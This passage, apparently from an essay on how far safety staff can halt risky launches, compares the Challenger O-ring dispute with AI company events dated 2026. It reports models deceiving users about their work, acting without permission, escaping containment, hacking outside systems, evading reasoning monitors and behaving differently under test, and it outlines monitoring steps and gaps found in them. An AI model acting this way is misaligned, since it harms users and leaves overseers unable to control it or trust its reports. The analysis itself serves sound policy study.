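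The Commission had similarly criticized the managers for looking only at flights with damaged rings. Those flights launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no clear pattern. A pattern appears once the undamaged flights are included. The figures below, from the Rogers Commission's published records, count flights with damage to the joints between segments.

| Flights before the accident | Joints at 63°F or colder | Joints at 66°F or warmer |
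|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 4 of 4 damaged | 3 of 20 damaged |
| The last 15, after NASA began a stronger leak test | 4 of 4 damaged | 2 of 11 damaged |

The second row covers only the 15 flights after NASA introduced the stronger pre-launch leak test, because the test could itself make damage more likely and all the coldest flights came after that change. The pattern remains among these flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the six damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 percent. This is strong evidence that cold mattered, although it doesn't show what would happen at 28°F. NASA never recovered the boosters from one of the 20 warmer flights, so nobody could inspect their joints.

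Boisjoly answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), written with the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues. They argued that the engineers did not have all the temperatures on Tufte's graph that evening. They also objected that the graph mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ by many degrees. At Challenger's launch, the air was at 36°F and the coldest part of the joint was at about 28°F. Finally, they argued that the graph measured the wrong thing because it combined different kinds of damage in one score. The engineers feared blow-by in particular, since it meant that a ring had failed to seal in time.

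The reply is fair to the engineers, who had only a few hours to prepare their charts, but it doesn't excuse the two organisations. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carefully analysed temperature and damage, though they had a year to do so after the January 1985 flight. Boisjoly told the teleconference that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rings responded to cold.

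A better graph might have persuaded Lund to stand by his first recommendation, but it probably would not have settled the argument as long as the engineers had to prove that the joint would fail. Thiokol already had a striking laboratory result. When engineers released a compressed ring, it kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had still not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. A sceptic could dispute this result because the test left out the gas pressure that helps a ring seal in a real booster. A sceptic could also have disputed Tufte's graph by pointing to the damage on warm flights.

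### What happened to the dissenters

Boisjoly wrote that the engineers who testified about the argument had been "punished in varying degrees" for their testimony, which is different from being punished for opposing the launch. Thiokol took McDonald off his job after he testified. Members of the Commission protested publicly, and members of Congress threatened the company's future NASA contracts. Thiokol then gave McDonald his position back and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed at the company for years and gave his account in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009).

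Boisjoly fared worse. He felt that managers had cut him off from NASA and that colleagues were shunning him. Within months he went on sick leave, and he never returned. He sued Thiokol without success. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award in 1988 for trying to stop the launch, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics. Ebeling, who had raised the alarm that afternoon but did not confront the managers that evening, said on television in 1996 that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

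Thiokol gave McDonald his position back because a presidential commission and Congress were watching how it treated him. If the joint had held on January 28, he and Boisjoly would have been two employees who had nearly delayed an important customer's launch over a danger that never appeared.

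## AI launches and training runs stopped after internal objections

AI safety staff have some advantages that the engineers at Boeing and Thiokol lacked. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model release after its researchers objected. OpenAI also paused training in August and again in September, but both pauses followed incidents in which its models escaped the systems meant to contain them.

### How AI safety staff differ from aerospace engineers

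AI researchers are harder to replace than Roger Boisjoly was, the Morton Thiokol engineer who objected to the Challenger launch. Thiokol had more reason to fear losing NASA's business than losing him. An AI company competes for researchers as well as customers, so its executives have more reason to listen to the researchers they want to keep.

Researchers at AI companies can also reach the public directly, and one who leaves can publish a warning the same day. The public learned of Boisjoly's objection only because a presidential commission questioned him after seven people had died. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists viral warnings from former researchers and employee resignations among the events that preceded a September staff meeting where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies.

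Owning shares can make it harder or easier for staff to object. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. As Carlsmith noted, staff who still hold shares may lose money by objecting. Once they have sold their shares, they can afford to resign, which was probably much harder for an engineer at Thiokol.

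AI safety staff can also gather evidence more easily than Thiokol, which could not safely fly a shuttle with very cold joints to see what happened. They can run an unreleased model through thousands of simulated tasks and count how often it lies. The count is less reliable if the model detects the test and behaves better as a result.

The main disadvantage for AI staff is that their field has no agreed measure of when a model is unsafe. Boeing engineers could at least cite guidance that the failure of one component should never cause a catastrophe. If an AI safety team finds that a model deceives users in a hypothetical 3 percent of tasks, executives can ask why 3 percent is too much, and the team has no standard to cite. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) doubt that such scores could settle the matter, arguing that an alignment test examines one component, while accidents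 often come from interactions among components, people and incentives. They recommend senior roles for safety personnel and rewards for "curmudgeons", employees who are critical of nearly everything.

If there is no agreed measure, staff can compare a new model with the previous one and object that the new one is worse, without having to say how much deception is acceptable. But they then accept whatever faults the previous model had, much as NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. The comparison also works only if staff repeat the tests each time. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the MCAS software's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the two versions differed in important ways.

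Finally, a company can restrict or withdraw an AI model after release, whereas NASA could not recall Challenger after launch. This makes some mistakes less serious, but it also gives executives an argument for releasing a model now and fixing it later.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, September 28) that OpenAI had dropped the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing.

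Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

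Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks the model to tidy a folder, and it also deletes files in a colleague's folder. If it reports this honestly, the user can restore the files that afternoon. If it claims to have renamed a few documents, nobody may notice the deletion until the backup has expired.

OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, the eve of its annual developer conference, and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said it would concentrate on the safety of future models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, pointed out that this did not rule out a later release.

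It is unclear who made the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets up a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders to recommend safeguards. Executives can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If OpenAI followed this process, the researchers supplied the evidence and executives accepted it, though they could have rejected it.

Probably no law required the cancellation. California's SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to release the model as long as the company followed its own framework and reported the risks truthfully. Under that framework, OpenAI holds back models with certain dangerous capabilities until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, but Jain's reasons concerned honesty and permission, not those capabilities. European law comes closer to requiring the cancellation, because it covers the risk of losing control over a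 model. But OpenAI would still have judged that risk by its own criteria, and it could have chosen to release the model only outside Europe.

Publicity is an unlikely cause, since the article that broke the news already contained Jain's explanation. OpenAI must have decided before it appeared.

Commercial reasons are more plausible. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and a cautious product manager might have objected to the same test results. The delay also hurt OpenAI relatively little. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and demand for it was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing capacity, Siddiqui reported. The same objection might have failed if OpenAI's best model had been a year old and a competitor had just overtaken it.

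Still, this is strong evidence that safety staff can change a launch. The model was better at the work customers pay for, and OpenAI was within weeks of releasing it. Without the tests for deception and unauthorised actions, the company would probably have gone ahead and learned about the faults from its users.

### Whether the next model was better

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed its next major model by only about a month. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which Jain had also used as the standard for GPT-6.1.

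| Fault | GPT-6.1 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading users about its work | Worse | Worse in two tests, where it more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file |
| Acting without permission | Worse | Probably better: it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks |
| Most other alignment tests | Not published | About the same |

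The cancellation therefore seems to have spared users a model that was worse on both faults. The next model improved on one of them, but the result on honesty is less encouraging. Leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than lying about an action, but a user who doesn't know that a file was missing may still rely on a faulty result. OpenAI released the model with added instructions in Codex, its coding assistant, that substantially reduce these omissions.

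OpenAI evidently did not require the new model to match its predecessor on every test. That may be reasonable, because a company that runs hundreds of tests will nearly always find that a few scores have dropped. But executives then decide which declines matter, and there is no published rule to hold them to.

The improvement in unauthorised actions may also be smaller than it looks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

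OpenAI's earlier decision, in March 2026, to postpone an erotic mode for ChatGPT indefinitely had more mixed causes. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) attributes it to internal objections about safety and mental health, high error rates in checking users' ages, and advisers' warnings that the feature could become a "suicide coach". But investors also had doubts, and OpenAI was moving away from risky consumer products. The site, which has since closed, is a weak source, and its account doesn't show that staff objections were decisive.

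### The August pause

The events of the summer and autumn overlapped, so it helps to see them in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into another company's systems during a test |
| August 7 | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
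| September 20 | A research model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses training again |
| September 28 | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | The second pause ends |

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced so that testers could see their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. MacRumors (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and noted similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

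OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before allowing it to resume. Early tests suggested that Astra, which was not involved in the breach, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced the two-week pause. It applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

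The monitoring works in four steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces.
2. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, including the model's actions and whatever reasoning it has written down.
3. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes.
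4. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, because under OpenAI's rule uncertainty is a reason to stop.

The rule protects only against behaviour that the monitors notice. Fortune (2026) cited research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

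Earlier monitoring had also missed a great deal. OpenAI admitted that it had not covered every training run in which models used tools. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) was more critical, drawing on three weeks of tests by two outside researchers of the system as it stood in July. They found several ways for a model to evade it, and discovered that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when their testing began. OpenAI's safety staff had therefore either missed these gaps or failed to get them closed.

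### What caused the August pause

The Hugging Face breach is enough to explain much of what OpenAI did in August, because even a company with no safety team would probably cut its models off from the internet after they broke into another company.

Safety work had a clearer influence on the delay of Astra. Tests revealed its hacking ability before any accident did, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, whether or not the company plans to release it. Without the tests and that commitment, OpenAI would have had less reason to treat Astra differently from its other models.

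It is uncertain whether the promise was legally binding. OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European law, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those duties. The risk procedures in the Frontier Governance Framework apply to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally. If courts and regulators accept this division, OpenAI could break some of its stricter promises about training without breaking the law. Staff who want a promise to be enforceable would then have to get it into the Frontier Governance Framework.

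Government pressure is harder to rule out. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so OpenAI had a reason to offer a delay before anyone demanded one.

OpenAI's coming share sale explains less of its decision, because Anthropic was preparing a sale too and made the opposite decision. A serious accident could ruin a sale, but so could falling behind competitors. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios.

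The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking and described much stronger protections against misuse. Users received the model slightly later and with better safeguards. That was an improvement on what the law required, but a much smaller one than keeping the model off the market.

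### The September pause and the rules that followed

OpenAI's tighter controls failed within five weeks. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and escaped from a restricted training environment. The shutdown mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*.

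That day, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company was already under pressure because another of its models had accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Anthropic's leaders had also called for companies to slow down, and Altman had backed the idea.

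The pause began on the day of the escape, so the escape was almost certainly its main cause. Safety staff may have had more influence on how long the pause lasted and what had to change before training resumed. A company without such staff might have fixed the DNS gap and restarted training the next morning.

The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards could have a more lasting effect than the pause. On September 28, the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. OpenAI proposed requiring staff to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that its documents could not yet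 be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and called full safety cases an aspiration.

By November the company also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. The review for staff use is especially important because the July and September incidents both happened inside OpenAI before any launch decision, so a safety team that could only block releases would have had no say over either.

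OpenAI has also replaced its unreliable means of shutting models down. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is designed to stop the output even if it breaks down itself. Someone still has to decide to intervene, so the system's speed is little use if staff hesitate.

Together, these rules require a justification for continuing rather than for stopping. That is the opposite of a minimum-compliance culture if reviewers sometimes refuse, but compliance would be only symbolic if they approved every model. The rules are too new to show which is true at OpenAI.

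### Anthropic's precautions

Anthropic responded more narrowly to its own incidents, pausing some evaluations after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. As with OpenAI's pauses, the incidents are enough to explain the decision.

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards is better evidence, because no accident preceded it. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required these safeguards. It applied them as a precaution because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

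No American law required these safeguards in May 2025, and the European duties for such models began only that August. Anthropic most likely applied them because its own framework had already set the threshold and the safeguards. Safety staff had done much of their persuading when they wrote that framework, long before the launch. The uncertain test result then counted in favour of caution, and nobody had to win a last-minute argument like the one at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch.

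The case shows that staff could get expensive protections added to a launch, but not that they could have stopped it, since Anthropic released the model. Adding protections is probably easier than stopping a launch, because the company can start earning from the model at once, even though a filter costs money and sometimes blocks harmless questions.

### A stop imposed by the government

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system in practice, although a June presidential order disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial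 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, longer than either of OpenAI's announced pauses, and affected models that customers were already using. It did not require safety staff to notice a problem or executives to accept their objection. A government can therefore stop a model even when every internal safeguard has failed, or when the company sincerely believes the model is safe.

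Government officials usually know less about a model than the people who built it, and they may intervene for reasons that have little to do with its dangers. An internal objection can also lead to a specific fix, as when OpenAI's researchers identified deception and unauthorised actions in GPT-6.1. Government intervention and internal objections can support each other if staff can tell executives that the government may act if the company doesn't. But the possibility of intervention also makes the effect of safety staff harder to measure, because any American company that has delayed a model since June 2026 may have done so partly to avoid a government order.

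### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Besides stopping launches, safety staff also reduce danger by training models to behave well and building systems to catch them if they don't. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

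An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic with probability 0.1, escapes the company's safeguards with probability 0.5, and is capable of succeeding with probability 0.01. The chance of a catastrophe is the product:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005

If safety staff halve the chance of escaping the safeguards, the risk falls by 0.00025. If a later model could succeed with probability 0.5, the risk starts at 0.025 and the same improvement reduces it by 0.0125, 50 times as much. Safety work that made little difference in July 2026 could therefore make a large difference a year or two later, but only if it is good enough by then.

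METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The judgement is limited evidence about safety staff. It covers models acting against their developers' intentions, not people misusing them, so it shows little about whether the ASL-3 filters have prevented anyone from getting help with a weapon. Safety staff also run many of the tests that show how capable a model is, and without those tests nobody could have known that limited capabilities were keeping the risk low.

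## AI safety teams dissolved and commitments weakened

Safety work that matters little for today's models may matter much more for later ones if the people doing it keep their jobs, resources and influence. Since May 2024, OpenAI has dissolved, merged or reorganised five groups that worked on safety. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026.

A headline about a "disbanded" safety team can refer to different events. The company may have renamed the team or changed its manager while its members carry on as before, or it may have ended the work. Executives may also have overruled the team long before they dissolved it, which does not show on an organisation chart. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, wrote that OpenAI had "closed most of its safety teams", but most of the staff who remained in those teams moved to other jobs at the company.

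### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

| Team | Dates | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | About 25 staff moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | Part of the work went to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Promote OpenAI's mission that AI should benefit everyone | Seven staff moved to other teams |
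| Safety Systems | Merged in July 2026 | Make released models safe | The team continues, but under the head of research and safety |
| Preparedness | Reorganised in July 2026 | Test models for catastrophic dangers | Senior staff divided the work by subject; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led Superalignment with Jan Leike. They aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. By December 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed their dangers, and Superalignment worked on systems that did not exist yet.

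After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the rest of the team that it was reassigning them. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that the team's work would become part of the company's wider research. In reply to Leike's criticism, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach based much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That may have been a sensible choice, but OpenAI had set up Superalignment to do different work.

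### The promised 20 percent of computing power

AI researchers need many specialised chips to train and study models, and companies have to decide which teams get them. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised that, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had obtained so far would go to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The New Yorker later estimated that this compute could be worth more than a billion dollars.

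*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20 percent. Executives also repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

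The 1 to 2 percent is not directly comparable with the promised 20 percent, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, and its total kept growing. If, hypothetically, it had 100 units then and 250 the following spring, a promise of 20 units throughout would have entitled the team to 8 percent of the larger total. A promise of 5 units in each of four years would have required only 2 percent. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the figure, and that the promise could even have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

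OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team after ten months. But when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say this, OpenAI probably did not plan to provide most of the chips later.

Executives knew what the Superalignment team wanted and refused it while the team still existed. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. A sixth said the team had lacked chips from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments about the team's budget. If so, the team's resources depended on one executive's standing, and a public promise did not protect them once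 he lost it.

Even so, the team had some effect. In December 2023 it published experiments on whether a weaker AI model can control a stronger one. Some people who cared about such problems stayed at OpenAI after the team was dissolved, but many left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had gone. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

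### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, partly to publish research more freely, and the team closed with his departure. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not specify what the other staff would do. The rest of the team's work may therefore have ended. Research on how AI affects employment does not replace advisers who tell executives that their company is unprepared, even if one team once did both jobs.

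Mission Alignment had only seven employees and a much broader task than Superalignment, though some journalists have called it Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes that task as promoting OpenAI's mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cites the company's own description, which was closer to technical safety: making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI called disbanding the team a routine reorganisation and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. He left five months later. There is no public evidence that executives had overruled the team or that a particular safeguard disappeared with it, so its closure is weaker evidence about OpenAI than the refusal of chips to Superalignment.

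### Safety under research

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became the interim head. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

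Chen argued that safety staff would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also told employees that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate, as Zeff reported for Wired. A team that sees a model during training can ask for different training, which is often a better remedy, and much easier for executives to accept, than the filter or delay it could request if it saw the model only a week before launch.

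Several safety experts had made this defence before the merger. When OpenAI absorbed its Superalignment team in 2024, they told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake, partly because it set safety researchers against everyone else.

Critics of the 2026 merger reply that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay a product, because the manager who decides its budget, pay and promotions also has models to finish. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change, traces this reporting line up to Chen, whose job is research. The European code of practice gives this criticism some support. Under the arrangement it recommends, the executive who monitors risk must not be responsible for research or products. Glaese therefore could not fill that role, though OpenAI could give it to someone else.

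The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, two months after the merger, is the best evidence so far, and it favours OpenAI. Jain's teams could evidently still stop a launch while reporting to research. But OpenAI lost fairly little by cancelling this one, and nobody outside the company knows how many other objections failed.

OpenAI's launch records from the years before and after July 2026 could settle much of the dispute by showing when safety staff first tested each model, what they asked for and what changed as a result. If Chen is right, safety staff should make their requests earlier after July 2026, and more of the expensive ones should succeed. The most useful cases would be those where Glaese or Chen wanted to go ahead and Jain did not. If Jain's teams lose nearly all of these and cannot appeal to anyone outside research, the critics are right, even if safety staff attend more meetings than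 before.

Several other leaders left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, along with Heidecke and Achiam. These exits are weak evidence of a dispute over safety, because OpenAI's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left too, and an unnamed source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had used Heidecke's departure to cut safety procedures and release products faster. Still, losing four experienced people within weeks can weaken a safety organisation whatever their reasons for leaving, because their successors need time to learn which executives will listen and which tests are unreliable.

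### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. OpenAI denied it on August 18, and a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its article.

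The two accounts match on most of the facts. Different senior staff now handle different dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to studying AI that improves itself. The accounts differ mainly on whether this arrangement still counts as a team, so the case is closer to a reorganisation than to an end of the work.

TNW objected that the reorganisation left no single team with the whole picture, though Jain presumably has it if all the specialists report to her. TNW also said that specialists who work next to engineers may get a problem fixed, while people can file warnings with a central team and forget them. In August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. A strong Preparedness team would have wanted that delay, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

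OpenAI's thresholds also require interpretation. The company had rated GPT-5.6 "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical". After the July breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI needed to explain the threshold if escaping its systems and attacking another company did not count as Critical. Another expert thought the definition might require a more serious kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. A company can weaken a commitment by interpreting it narrowly without changing its text, and a safety team with less authority will find that harder to prevent.

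### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready when a model was about to reach the next level. It replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Subject | Original policy, 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
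|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for the next level | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause; Anthropic would delay if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Some are Anthropic's own plans, others are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Conditions that Anthropic had to meet before continuing | Published goals, with public grades for progress |

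Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and that it would fall behind if it stopped alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. The company also thought it might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements without help. For example, protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments probably requires help from national security agencies.

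Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors did not make similar promises. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives safety staff little to rely on. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had largely replaced firm commitments with its own judgement of what was reasonable. He also credited the old policy with achievements including the ASL-3 safeguards and the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote.

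The revision matters most for future launches. The old policy had largely settled the argument over Claude Opus 4's safeguards long before the model launched. Under the revised policy, staff who want a pause for a much more capable model must persuade executives that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the danger is significant, and executives could dispute either point.

Some Anthropic employees who worry about catastrophic risks publicly defended the new policy, so it would be wrong to assume that the company overruled its safety staff. These employees may have concluded that the old promise was unrealistic, or that regular public reports would do more good than a pause that nobody expected to happen. Safety staff can keep their jobs and influence while a company's commitments weaken, because they may agree with the change.

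California's SB 53 probably offers little protection against such revisions, since it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification. Three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 feared that the company might go back on a recent safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it had not abandoned the commitment.

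### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers have made similar changes, though less is known about their internal arguments. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. Meta said these staff would continue to support responsible development. It presented the move as a way to bring safety work closer to the products, as OpenAI did three years later.

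In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and a Google colleague explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The pledge covered how people use AI, and Google kept its separate safety framework for dangerous capabilities. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation.

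Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revision within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revised version in August, after releasing its Grok 4 model in July.

These cases make it unlikely that only OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened their commitments. They show much less about safety staff, because it is not publicly known whether anyone at Google, Meta or xAI objected. The evidence that executives overruled a safety team comes mainly from OpenAI, whose former employees have talked to journalists more than most.

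### Whether restraint only helps careless rivals

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is a common argument against doing more than the law requires. The argument is that if a careful company stops development, a less careful one takes the lead. The dangerous model then arrives at about the same time but with less testing, and the careful company has lost customers, researchers and influence over future rules.

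The strength of the argument depends on how likely a pause is to change the lead and how much worse the rival would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the leading company's next model could cause a catastrophe. The careful company's model has a 5 percent chance of doing so, or 3 percent if the company pauses to improve its safeguards. The rival's model has a 10 percent chance. If the pause gives the rival the lead with probability q, the risk in percent is:

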